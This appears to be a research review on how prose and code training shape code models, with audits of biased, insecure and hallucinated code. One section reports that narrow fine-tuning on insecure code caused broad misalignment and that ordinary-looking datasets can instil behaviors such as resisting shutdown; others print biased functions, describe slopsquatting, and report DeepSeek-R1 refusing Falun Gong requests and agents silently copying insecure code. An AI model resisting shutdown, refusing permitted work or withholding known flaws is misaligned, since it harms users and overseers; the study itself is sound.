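Developers of code models usually choose a mix that is mostly code. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) compared three mixes: all code; 85 percent code, 10 percent text and 5 percent mathematics; and 70 percent code, 20 percent text and 10 percent mathematics. The third mix gave the best results. The report suggests that text and mathematics may improve programming once there is enough of them. Since both increased together, the comparison cannot show how much the text contributed.

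A later report, *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), used the Qwen ratios as one starting point and arrived at 78 percent code, 12 percent text and 10 percent mathematics. The developers wanted a model that also understood ordinary language well, so this mix may not be the best for programming alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment without mathematics as a separate ingredient. They trained 117 models on code alone, 117 on a mix with 30 percent text, and 117 on a mix with 70 percent text. The models had between 200 million and 3.8 billion parameters. They then measured how well each model predicted a company's private code, which was not in the training data.

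Luo and colleagues found that text helped only when the model was very small or had little code to learn from. For a model with 940 million parameters, code alone was better at every amount of training they examined. The comparison counts only code tokens, so a model trained on the mix with 30 percent text was trained on as much code as the code-only model, and on about 43 percent more tokens in total, but it still predicted code less well. The evidence that text helps very small models is weaker, because some of those models are smaller than any the researchers say they trained, and the results for them apparently come from extending the fitted curves.

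Aryabumi and colleagues also found that training on code alone was best for programming. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100 percent. Scores on HumanEval and MBPP rose steadily with the share of code. The model trained only on code scored about 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25 percent code, and the model trained only on text solved none of the problems.

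The Qwen result seems to contradict these two studies. Size is an unlikely explanation, since Luo and colleagues found that text helped less as models grew, and the Qwen model was the largest. The mathematics may have helped, or the Qwen developers may have had better text. Luo's measure could also miss a benefit that appears when a user describes a task in English, because a model can predict the next line of a company's code without reading a request. But the problems Aryabumi and colleagues used also come with English descriptions, and text did not help on them.

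English inside code files may provide much of the benefit that developers hope to get from training models on prose. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) reports that Llama 2 and other models improved at programming after further training on code with added comments. A comment next to a line of code shows what the words mean in a program, which a news article rarely does.

### What more code does to other abilities

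Two studies asked the opposite question, whether learning code changes how well models handle ordinary language and facts. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained models with 374 million parameters in two settings:

- In the "competitive" setting, every model learned from 132 billion tokens, and code replaced text. The share of code ranged from 0 to 90 percent.
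- In the "additive" setting, every model learned from 132 billion tokens of text, and the researchers added code on top, up to an equal amount.

The first setting keeps the total amount of training the same, so a model trained on more code is trained on less text. The second avoids this reduction in text, but adding code increases the total amount of training. The researchers therefore also trained text-only models for the same total amounts, and they repeated each mix with five random starting points.

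More code improved performance on tasks with structured answers. In one such task, a model must turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula like `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake)`. On new sentence structures, the fitted trend rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the competitive setting, and by 16.5 in the additive one. Petty and colleagues found that the models had become better at putting the right words in the right places, and that they generally had not merely learned to balance their parentheses. Arithmetic also improved, although in the competitive setting it peaked at 40 to 50 percent code.

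Other abilities declined with more code. The models became worse at rewriting active sentences as passive ones, at working out what a speaker implies, and at general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses appeared in both settings. In the additive setting, the amount of text stayed the same as code was added, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain them. Petty and colleagues suggest that the falling share of text matters. A small network may also have too little capacity to store everything it learns from both text and code.

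Aryabumi and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They report in their summary that adding code improved world knowledge, measured with two sets of factual questions, by 4.2 percent relative to training on text alone. But the model with this gain was trained in stages, first on equal amounts of text and code, then on another 200 billion tokens that were 90 percent text. It scored 22.2 percent higher on the factual questions than a model trained on equal amounts throughout.

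Aryabumi and colleagues got results that agreed with those of Petty and colleagues' competitive setting when they, too, mixed text and code from the start and kept the total amount of data fixed. Compared with training on text alone, world knowledge was 3.4 percent lower with 25 percent code, 31 percent lower with 75 percent code, and 86 percent lower with code alone. The two studies therefore differ mainly in the order of training. Training on code early need not reduce a model's world knowledge if enough text follows.

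One result doesn't fit this explanation. Aryabumi and colleagues gave some models a final stage of training on 40 billion tokens of high-quality data. World knowledge, measured by factual questions, improved by 3.1 percent when this data contained no code, and by 10.1 percent when code replaced a fifth of it. The study does not establish why the improvement was larger with code.

The model trained only on code provides the best evidence about where facts come from. It scored only 18.3 percent below the text-only model on reasoning tests written in ordinary language, so it could still handle some English. Its much larger loss on factual questions is therefore probably due to a lack of facts rather than poor English. Larger models might pick up more facts from code comments, but the result suggests that general text supplies most of what a model knows about the world.

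Increasing the share of code in the training data to improve programming may thus reduce a model's knowledge of the subjects its programs deal with. The model could make more mistakes in a list of member states, or be less likely to impose an outside definition on a company's data. Neither study tested these effects, because the factual questions did not involve code and the programming problems needed few facts.

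### Shared representations inside models

If a model processed prose and code completely separately, it would be hard to see how a fact from an article could enter a program. Researchers can look for a connection inside the network with a method called the logit lens. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The model normally calculates the next token from the last layer's list. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer's list to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

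Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used this method on Llama 2 as it read Python programs. After a comma in a list such as `[1.0, 2.0,`, the next token should be another value. But on average across 6,923 commas, the state in the middle layers was closer to "and", the word that would continue a list in English. Python also has an `and` operator, but it cannot follow a comma.

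The researchers then changed the model's internal state to test whether such words affect the output. In Python, `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` both produce the numbers from 0 to 4, but the second states the starting point. When the researchers added the model's numbers for "start" and subtracted those for "end" in a middle layer, Llama 2 switched from the short form to the long one in up to 67 percent of 159 cases, which didn't change what the programs did. English words can therefore influence how the model writes code. But "start" and "end" are also common names in programs, so the model may have learned their role from code or its documentation.

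*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in two Llama models translating programs from one programming language to another. In the second half of the layers, the models' internal states were often closest to English words, including words that programming languages also use. The models appeared to pass through something close to English even when the input and output were both code.

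Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons, or small units of the network, that were active mainly for one language. They could switch off neurons specific to English with little damage to the models' predictions of code. This does not rule out shared representations, because their method selects neurons that respond to only one or two languages, so the group they switched off would not include neurons that serve both English and code.

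Newer models can represent a task internally in a way that is largely independent of the programming language. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) tested 26 models by hiding the request after they had processed it. The strongest could still write correct code, so they must have stored what the function should do. Knowledge from prose could plausibly influence a program at this stage, before the model has written any code.

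These studies make it more likely that such an influence exists, but they do not show where the knowledge came from. All the Llama models were trained on both text and code, so a shared representation could have developed from comments and tutorials as well as from general prose.

### Insecure code and ordinary conversation

Further evidence of a link comes from models trained on code and then tested in conversation. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models on insecure code led to broad misalignment, meaning that the models also behaved in ways their developers did not want on subjects outside programming. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of several cases in which narrow training data changed a model's general behavior.

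Such effects are hard to predict. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to produce 6,575 training datasets that looked ordinary but caused one of eight chosen behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. When machine learning researchers read examples from 64 datasets and tried to predict a behavior each dataset caused, they were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

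The insecure-code result shows that learning from programs can affect how a model talks. It does not show the reverse, that learning from prose makes a model misread a request for a program. The training also changed the model's general conduct rather than its understanding of a word such as "quarter", and it was a short, specialized stage, while most of a model's background knowledge comes from pretraining.

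### Tracing a mistake to its source

The evidence that models learn from text is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. The code-only model knew few facts about the world, so such facts probably come mostly from text. A particular fact may still have come from code. For example, many online shops need a list of European Union countries to calculate tax, so a model could have copied an outdated list from an old program.

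Code and writing about code are the more likely source of technical conventions, such as counting from zero. The meanings of ordinary words are the hardest to trace, because words like "average", "new" and "largest" appear in articles, comments and function names. Studies of training mixes report scores for whole sets of tasks, and none of those described here traces an individual wrong program to the text that caused it.

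This evidence lacks an experiment that gives the same misleading requests to two models that differ only in the prose they were trained on. For the astronaut spreadsheet, researchers could train both models on the same code and the same amount of prose, but replace every article about the Space Shuttle in one model's data with articles on other subjects. They would also need to remove comments about the Shuttle from both models' code. Removing all prose would not work because, as Petty and colleagues note, a model with almost no natural-language training would struggle to understand the prompt.

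Both models would then calculate average mission lengths from tables in which counting "STS" gives the wrong result. If the model trained without Shuttle articles made this mistake less often but did equally well on ordinary requests, the articles would be the likely cause. If both made it equally often, they had probably picked up the pattern from the table in the prompt. Researchers would need to train each version several times, since two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance.

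Cost limits the size of the models. Aryabumi and colleagues needed 13,824 chip-hours to train one model with 2.8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and a model that small would fail many programming tasks for reasons unrelated to these side effects. Instead of having the models write programs, researchers could write a correct and an incorrect program and measure the probability each model assigns to each, as in the test with swapped built-in functions.

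A version of this experiment that needs less compute would start from two copies of a capable existing model and train one of them further on articles about an invented subject, such as a fictional space program with its own mission codes. The other copy would be trained on the same number of articles about something else. The invented codes could not have appeared in the earlier training data of either copy, so a difference in their programs would have to come from the new articles. This would show that a fact learned from prose can override a user's request, but not how often that happens with facts from a model's original training.

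## Audits of generated code for social bias, irrelevant context and invented packages

Researchers audit generated code to estimate how often side effects occur. They send a model hundreds of prompts and count how many of the resulting programs contain something the prompts did not call for. The rates depend heavily on the prompts' wording.

### Early findings from Codex and ChatGPT

In 2021, the OpenAI researchers who built Codex tested it for social assumptions by giving it the first line of a function and reading the completions. After `def gender(x):`, Codex often wrote code that allowed for only two genders. After `def race(x):`, many completions sorted people into a few separate categories, and several recognized only "white", "black" and "none". A function with such a name has to classify people somehow, but the specific categories came from Codex, not the prompt.

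The researchers also compared what GPT-3 wrote about different groups with what Codex wrote about them in code comments. When the subject was Islam, both models used the words "terrorist" and "violent" more often than they did for other religions. But negative words were not especially common near the names of groups in the comments of the GitHub code used to fine-tune Codex, so Codex probably learned the association from general text, before its training on code. This is unusually direct evidence that the association came from prose, but it concerns comments, which do not affect what a program does.

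A better-known example dates from December 2022, a few days after the release of ChatGPT. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked it for a Python function that checks whether someone would be a good scientist, based on the person's race and gender. He posted the answer on Twitter:

```python
def is_good_scientist(race, gender):
    if race == "white" and gender == "male":
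        return True
    else:
        return False
```

Piantadosi's request specified race and gender as the only inputs, but ChatGPT added the rule that only white men qualify. Most of the scientists in history books are white men, and the model may have turned this pattern in who became famous into a test of who is capable. It would have been better to write a function that ignored both inputs, or to reply that race and gender can't be used to judge scientific ability. We can't tell from one posted answer how often ChatGPT would have written the same thing.

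### Counting biased functions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the first systematic audits in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*. Each prompt contained two finished functions, one that finds bad cars and one that finds delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. They varied the adjective and the attribute to make 392 prompts and collected ten completions of each from every model. They then trained a classifier to detect completions that singled out a group in a discriminatory way, and it flagged 82.6 percent of Codex's completions.

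These prompts leave little room for a harmless answer. The finished functions pick out cars that are "weak" and apples that are "red", and the third function already connects a judgment about people with their ethnicity. The rate rose with model size, from 9.4 percent for the smallest version of CodeGen to 62.7 percent for the largest. The researchers conclude that larger models learn more social bias, but the rise may also reflect that larger models are better at continuing a pattern, which here means naming a group. Codex's rate was 82.4 percent for randomly chosen positive adjectives, such as "superb", and 80.2 percent for the main set of negative ones, which fits the second explanation.

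Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, gave models 334 plain-English coding requests about income, employment and health insurance. They ran each generated function on pairs of people who differed in only one attribute, and counted the function as biased if the result changed. For gender, the share of biased functions ranged from 13.5 percent for Google's PaLM 2 to 49.1 percent for Claude Instant. GPT-4's rate was 38.9 percent for gender and 39.5 percent for age, but 3.0 percent for race. One of its functions rated job candidates between 30 and 50 as more employable than others.

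In Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, each of the 343 prompts describes a person's attributes and asks for a yes-or-no decision, without suggesting which attributes to use. One prompt asks for a condition that selects people who are suitable to be journalists. A model wrote a function that amounts to this:

```python
def suitable_for_journalist(self):
    return (self.major == "journalism"
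            and self.gender != "transgender")
```

A degree in journalism is a reasonable requirement, but being transgender has no bearing on whether someone can report the news. The code gives different answers for two people with the same degree and skills if only one of them is transgender, even though the description doesn't include this distinction.

The layout of the prompt may have contributed. Gender is the first attribute in the printed example, and "transgender" is the first value listed for it. The only possible majors are journalism and communication, and everyone's communication skills are "high" or "very high", so every candidate looks suitable. If the model has learned that selection rules usually reject somebody, the prompt gives it few relevant attributes on which to base a rejection.

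The four models in this audit also differed in which groups they favored. When their functions treated people differently by race, GPT-3.5 tended to favor Black people, Google's codechat-bison favored white people, and Code Llama favored Asian people. We would expect more agreement if all the models had simply absorbed one stereotype from the web. The researchers suggest that differences in training data and later training explain this.

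The temperature setting mattered almost as much as the choice of model. When the researchers lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes the output less random, Code Llama's rate of biased functions rose from 28.5 to 65.2 percent, while codechat-bison's fell from 40.1 to 19.4 percent. Someone using Code Llama at the lower temperature would therefore get more than twice as many biased functions as the main results suggest.

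*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited 11 models with about 1,000 prompts on hiring, college admissions, medical treatment and a few other subjects. Most of the models wrote admissions functions that scored applicants higher if their parents had high incomes or doctorates. These functions showed less bias by gender and race, perhaps because developers have worked longest on reducing those two biases.

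The researchers also asked the models for test cases, which are sample inputs that programmers use to check a function. When the function estimated HIV risk, the models often made the high-risk person a Black man. The prompt asked for a race and a gender but did not specify them. In the United States, HIV is more common among Black men than in the population as a whole, so the models may have drawn on a true statistic. Using it for every example would still be a poor way to test software for a varied group of patients.

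The table summarizes the audits that report a share of biased functions. The first row includes several sizes of the same models.

| Audit | Prompts | Models | Share counted as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 392 | 6 | 9.4 to 82.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, gender | 334 | 5 | 13.5 to 49.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, race | 334 | 5 | 0.9 to 3.0% |
| Rabbi and colleagues, any of seven attributes | 343 | 4 | 28.3 to 60.6% |

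Most of these models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The definition of bias also differs between rows, so a higher rate in one row than in another does not mean that models got worse.

### How much the wording matters

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, by Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), measures how bias changes when the prompt lets the model choose which personal attributes to use. The researchers asked GPT-4o for functions that assess credit risk and ran them on the records of 1,000 people. When the prompt told the model to use every listed attribute, changing a person's sex made a substantial difference to the results of 62 percent of the functions. When the model could choose, this fell to 21 percent. For age, the rate rose from 85 to 94 percent.

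Much of the bias by sex thus came from telling the model to use sex, but GPT-4o still chose to use it in about a fifth of its functions. The researchers also asked for functions that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, again letting the model choose which attributes to use. Sex changed the result in 78 percent of these functions, and race in none. GPT-4o has certainly read about income differences between racial groups, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why race had no effect. Its developers had probably trained it to avoid race in such decisions.

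The income task also shows why audits have trouble identifying a cause. Its data come from a US census file that includes sex and race, which many machine learning courses use for practice. The generated function would look the same whether the model had learned from articles that men earn more on average or had copied thousands of public exercises that use every column to make a prediction.

Repeated runs suggest that some prompts produce biased code much more often than others. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, 52.1 percent of GPT-4-turbo's functions showed age bias. If every prompt had carried that same risk, about 4 percent of prompts would have produced age bias in all five of their functions, but the actual figure was 18.3 percent. The average therefore combines prompts that nearly always produce bias with others that rarely do, and it would change with a different mix of prompts.

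Researchers would need a sample of real requests to estimate how often such functions occur in real use. Many requests have nothing to do with people, but a personnel file usually contains birth dates and often gender, so a prompt that lists these attributes is realistic. A single function can also affect many people if a company runs it on every applicant.

### When an attribute is relevant

Most audits treat a function as biased if its result changes when only a protected attribute changes. This rule works for code about journalists, but not for every medical calculation. The usual upper limit for hematocrit, the blood measurement in the BIRD question, is lower for women than for men. A function that flags high values should therefore take sex into account, but an audit that applied the rule without exception would count it as biased.

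A harder example is estimating kidney function, which doctors do by measuring a substance in the blood called creatinine. A widely used formula from 2009 included age and sex, and raised the result by 15.9 percent if the patient was recorded as Black. This could make a patient's kidneys look healthier than they were and delay a place on the transplant list. A 2021 version removed race but kept age and sex. A model trained mostly on older material may write the 2009 formula when asked for a kidney function calculator, and someone who doesn't know the history would have no reason to object. Both versions give different results for men and women, so telling them apart takes medical knowledge.

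Audits handle this problem differently. Du and colleagues limited their audit to 95 treatments that they considered gender-neutral, so that a patient's sex should not affect who is treated first. Huang and colleagues counted education and occupation as protected attributes, although many employers have good reasons to consider a candidate's education. Their figures for those two attributes therefore include functions that most people would find acceptable.

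*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), reuses the hiring, admissions and treatment tasks from *FairCoder*. It treats a patient's age as a legitimate medical factor but a job candidate's age as a protected attribute. Even so, the medical functions had the highest rate of bias, 81 percent when the models wrote code directly. The researchers suggest that medical subjects trigger more social associations. The difference may also come from the attributes tested, because the medical prompts include income and insurance status, and some real health systems take insurance into account.

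That study mainly tested whether models write fairer code if they reason first. Across nine openly available models, reasoning lowered the average bias rate from 64 to 40 percent. But the four models with the largest declines also wrote much worse code when they reasoned, according to an automatic quality check. Llama 2 went from 80 to 18 percent biased, while its quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.27. The audit checks for scoring rules that favor a group, so a broken or incomplete function can pass because it has none. For the other five models, the average fell only from about 61 to 56 percent.

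Some models produced sound reasoning and then wrote code that didn't follow it. In one case, a model's reasoning included a reminder to be careful about bias, but the function it then wrote gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

### A sensitive place name

Audits can also test whether an irrelevant detail changes a program. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported such an effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. CrowdStrike's researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer. Without these details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent.

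A program needs the same security wherever its owner is. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content had given words such as "Tibet" negative associations, which then affected its code as well. This would be the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found, which was that training on insecure code changed how models behaved in conversation. CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage certain customers.

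CrowdStrike also found that the model refused about 45 percent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. The researchers ran a downloaded copy of the model, so the refusals came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

The refusals fit the explanation based on political training, but they do not establish that this training also caused the security flaws. The two prompts also differ by more than the word "Tibet", since the second mentions an industrial control system. A comparison with the same system in another region would isolate the effect of the place name. CrowdStrike also tried many details, and the largest of many differences tends to overstate the true effect. Anyone can download the model, so other researchers can repeat the test.

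If the effect is real, the model learned the association in training, but perhaps not from ordinary prose. Developers usually teach rules about political content in a later stage of training, with examples written for the purpose.

### Insecure code already in the project

Insecure code can also come from the prompt. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers found that Codex made more mistakes on a new problem when the prompt included earlier solutions with subtle bugs than when those solutions were correct. The gap was wider for larger models.

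*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether today's coding agents do the same in real projects. The researchers removed a piece of code from a C or C++ project and asked an agent to replace it. They prepared a secure and an insecure version of similar code elsewhere in the project and kept everything else the same. For example, the secure version might check that data fits into the available memory, while the insecure version leaves out the check.

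They used 20 such tasks and ran each version five times with five agents. All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 to 42 percent. The effect was much smaller in a second test, in which three agents wrote a new web application in a project with finished applications that it did not depend on. Compared with an empty project, insecure applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

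Because only the neighboring code changed, the design identifies the cause far more clearly than an audit of social bias can. The agents also had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked three of them to review their own insecure code, they found the specific flaw in about 70 percent of cases. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8 percent of its insecure programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The agents followed the neighboring code when they should have relied on what they knew about security. This is the opposite of the mistake models made in ThonPy, the made-up language that counts from one, where they relied on what they had learned and neglected the prompt.

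Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, found a similar effect with 145 tasks based on real security flaws. In one task, the model has to write the part of an image-reading library that reads the width and height of a GIF. The request does not mention that either could be zero, which would make the program divide by zero and crash. When the prompt included the library's code for another image format, which rejects zero, GPT-5.4 copied the check in every run. When the prompt instead included any of four other selections of code that lacked such a check, the model left it out every time.

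Across all tasks and six models, adding one insecure example increased the share of programs that worked but were open to attack by 6.3 percentage points. Security-related code from an unrelated project had almost no effect. Irrelevant content in a prompt evidently does not always make models write worse code, which makes the DeepSeek result more surprising. But this test did not include political subjects or DeepSeek-R1.

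Insecure examples are common in real projects. In 74 of the 145 tasks, the project contained unfixed code with the same weakness before the researchers changed anything.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually install packages, which are collections of code that others have published under a name. A model can recommend a package that sounds right but does not exist. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues counted such cases in *We Have a Package for You!*, first published in 2024. They collected 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models and compared the recommended packages with the official lists for both languages.

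Of about 2.2 million package recommendations, 19.7 percent were for packages that did not exist, with more than 205,000 different invented names among them. Commercial models invented packages at an average rate of 5.2 percent, and openly available models at 21.7 percent. The researchers also took prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten answers in 43 percent of cases and in none in 39 percent.

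If a model often recommends the same invented package, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name and wait for people to install it. This is known as slopsquatting, and it resembles an older trick in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages. OpenAI's researchers found that Codex rarely suggested a harmful package on its own, but when they typed the beginning of a misspelled name that had once belonged to such a package, Codex completed it.

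The wording of a request can greatly affect how often models use invented packages. In 2025, Lukas Twist and colleagues tested six models for the paper *Library Hallucinations in LLMs*. When a request misspelled a package name by one letter, models used a nonexistent package in up to 26 percent of tasks. When a request named a package that the researchers had made up, models used it in up to 99 percent of tasks. Requests that mentioned a time, such as those for a recent package, led to invented names in up to 84 percent of tasks. These are worst-case rates, the highest for any model and wording, and don't measure how often ordinary requests fail. Models released since may do better.

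An invented package is weaker evidence about a model's use of world knowledge than a biased function or an outdated list of countries. Code that leaves transgender people out of journalism reflects an idea about people, but an invented package is just a likely name that the model produces when it has no fact to use. The model probably learned what package names look like from code, installation instructions and programming forums. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7 percent of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages, so the models had apparently confused the two languages in some cases.

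Invented packages are also easier to catch than most other side effects, since a program can look up every name in the official list. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for another. But if an attacker has registered the name, the agent gets no error because the installation succeeds.

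## Studies of people who program in plain language

Software can check a package name against an official list, but it can't check what a user meant that way. When a program rests on a wrong assumption about the request, the user often has to notice it, sometimes without being able to read code. Liu and colleagues watched 24 people try to do this in 2023. The study used Codex, so it is a poor guide to how often today's models fail, but its detailed record of how people reacted to wrong results is still useful.

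### Two spreadsheet interfaces

The participants came from 11 industries, and all had used spreadsheets. Ten of the 24 had little or no programming experience, or only enough for small, occasional tasks. Each participant had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks:

- Find out how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won.
- Calculate the average mission length for each astronaut.
- Mark the houses that dated from 1970 or later, had a basement and had undergone a renovation.

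The researchers described the tasks in a long-winded way so that participants would choose their own words. This seems to have worked, since two people's first requests for the same task typically shared only 14 to 34 percent of their text.

Both interfaces used the Codex add-in from the astronaut example, so participants saw results but no code. Half of the participants used an interface that also returned a grounded utterance, the editable restatement that helped the journalist. The other half used an interface built on general advice for writing requests. It encouraged them to split the task into steps and to state what form the result should take, such as a new column of numbers. It also had a "Final check" switch, which they used to confirm that interpreting the request required no outside knowledge.

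The switch was meant only to make people think about their wording and did not change the prompt. The researchers did not test it separately from the other advice, so we can't tell whether it helped. It also relies on people recognizing outside knowledge when they use it. The astronaut table has a column of hours and a column of missions, so someone asking for the average mission length could honestly confirm that the request needed nothing else. Yet Codex responded to this request with code that counted the letters "STS".

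### Turning code back into English

Liu and colleagues did not use a language model to write the grounded utterances. They built a conventional program that analyzes the generated Python and describes each operation with a fixed phrase. For one question about New Orleans, Codex wrote this line, in which `df` is the user's table:

```python
df[df['Host City'] == 'New Orleans']['Winner'].count()
```

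The interface displayed it as three steps:

1. select rows where column Host City is New Orleans
2. select column Winner
3. count

The program works out what type of data each operation applies to before it chooses a phrase, because the same symbol can do different things. In `df['Missions']`, the square brackets pick out a column, but in `df['Missions'].str[0]`, the second pair picks out the first character of each cell. The program also hides Python's zero-based counting by adding one to each position it displays and subtracting one when the user resubmits the text.

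These restatements describe the code rather than the request, so a wrong assumption in the code also appears in the restatement. The method covers only common operations, and it failed for 13 of the 159 requests that participants made with this interface.

A restatement also has to work as a request. Liu and colleagues tested this with a round trip. They generated a program from a request, restated it, generated a second program from the restatement and compared the two. They used problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow as well as their participants' own requests:

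| Source of the requests | Requests | Identical code | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 126 | 58.7% | 85.7% |
| Study participants | 191 | 72.8% | 84.8% |

Codex sometimes added a harmless line that made two equivalent programs look different, so the output matters more than the code. The output changed in about 15 percent of cases even though nobody had edited the restatement. Someone who corrects one step and resubmits the text therefore can't be sure the other steps will stay the same.

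The test measures consistency, not correctness. If the restatement of the New Orleans program led Codex to again count the rows with New Orleans as host city, the round trip would pass even though the answer was wrong.

### The city and its football team

Several participants got a count of the three games played in New Orleans instead of the one game that the city's team, the New Orleans Saints, had won. Participants phrased the question in different ways, with these results:

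| What the participant asked for | What the program counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super Bowls the city of New Orleans has won | Games with New Orleans as host city | 3 |
| Times the city of New Orleans appears in the winners column | Games with New Orleans as host city | 3 |
| Rows with "New Orleans" in the winner column | Games whose winner is exactly "New Orleans" | 0 |
| Super Bowls the New Orleans Saints have won | Games whose winner is "New Orleans Saints" | 1 |

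The program did not link the city to its team until a participant supplied the team's name. Codex had very probably learned about the Saints from its training text, and their full name was in the "Winner" column. In the written instructions, the researchers pointed out that each city has its own home team and gave Denver and Baltimore as examples, but Codex received only the request and the table.

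So the model failed to apply useful knowledge here, whereas the "STS" rule was an assumption it added. An instruction to ignore background knowledge would not have fixed the New Orleans count, and might have made such errors more common, because the model needed that kind of knowledge to answer the question as the first participant worded it. The "Final check" could have helped by prompting the user to write "New Orleans Saints", but a football fan may not think of the team's name as outside knowledge.

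Codex may have chosen the wrong column by matching words. "Host City" is the only column where "New Orleans" appears alone in a cell, and exact-match filters are among the most common lines in this kind of code. The word "city" in the request also matches the column's heading, although a participant who left it out got the same column. Neither explanation fully accounts for the second row of the table, where the participant named the winners column and the program still used the host city.

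That participant used the interface with restatements and easily saw what had gone wrong: "immediately, I saw that it picked from the 'Host City'". Another participant edited the three steps, replacing "Host City" with "Winner" and "New Orleans" with "New Orleans Saints", and got the right answer.

### Averages without a calculation

In the astronaut task, one participant asked for a column with the average flight hours per mission. Codex wrote out 23 numbers, one for each astronaut, instead of code to calculate them, and the program copied them into the sheet.

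Dividing each astronaut's hours by the number of missions in the table shows that 13 of the 23 numbers are right. Joseph Acaba's is correct at 1,653.5, although the "STS" rule gave the wrong result for him. The ten wrong numbers come from dividing the right hours by the wrong number of missions. Thomas Akers spent 814 hours in space on four missions, or 203.5 hours per mission, but the list has 407, as if he had flown two. Neil Armstrong's number is 205 instead of 102.5. Six of the eight astronauts who flew three or four missions have a wrong number.

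These errors are harder to notice than the ones from the "STS" rule. The list has no empty cells to make a user suspicious, and most of the numbers a user might check are right. If the user later corrects an astronaut's hours, the average will not change, because no formula connects them. The interface also displayed no grounded utterance for this program that could have helped the user notice the errors, presumably because a list of finished numbers contains no steps to describe.

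The participant then asked for total flight hours divided by the number of missions, and this time Codex wrote a calculation. Judging by the restatement, the code counted the opening parentheses in each missions cell to get the number of missions. Most missions in the table have a spacecraft's name in parentheses, so this rule works for everyone except the three astronauts who flew before the Space Shuttle.

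Background knowledge probably didn't cause the list of numbers, since the table contained everything Codex needed. Liu and colleagues sorted the failures in all 293 requests into 12 types, such as using the wrong column, overwriting existing data or giving only part of the answer. These types describe what was wrong with a program but not what caused the error, so we can't use the study to estimate how often world knowledge misled Codex.

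### What the restatements changed

Every participant finished all three tasks, but they decided for themselves when they were done. The researchers also counted a few slightly wrong results as successes if the person had only misread the instructions. The tables had about 25 rows, so people could check answers by hand, which they could not do with thousands of rows.

In an earlier, informal trial, five spreadsheet users had only a box for typing requests, with no restatements or advice. When a result was wrong, they reworded the request about twice on average and then gave up. Both later interfaces may therefore have helped people persist, but the trial was too small and too different from the main study to establish this.

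The two groups in the main study did about equally well. Their types of failure and their ratings of mental effort and ease of use did not differ significantly. Participants with restatements took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average, and those with general advice took 27 minutes 51 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of requests they needed to reach a solution did not differ significantly either, even in the house task, where the averages were 4.50 with restatements and 2.42 with general advice but varied widely from person to person. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a sizable advantage for either interface.

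The two groups did differ significantly in how they reworded their requests. In the house task, Codex often checked only one or two of the three conditions. Participants with restatements could see which conditions the program had covered, so they kept that part and asked for the rest. They moved on to a next step like this 11 times in that task, compared with twice in the other group, which also helps explain why they made more requests. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the difference, because it appears to treat all the rewordings as independent, although each participant made about 12 requests.

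The other reported benefits come from what people said in the sessions and interviews. Participants with restatements felt they understood the results better and had more control. Seven of the 12 picked up phrases from the restatements and used them in later requests. One participant started copying exact column names because he did not trust the model to connect a renovation with the column "yr_renovated". He was learning to write requests that relied less on the model's background knowledge.

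### When almost any wording works

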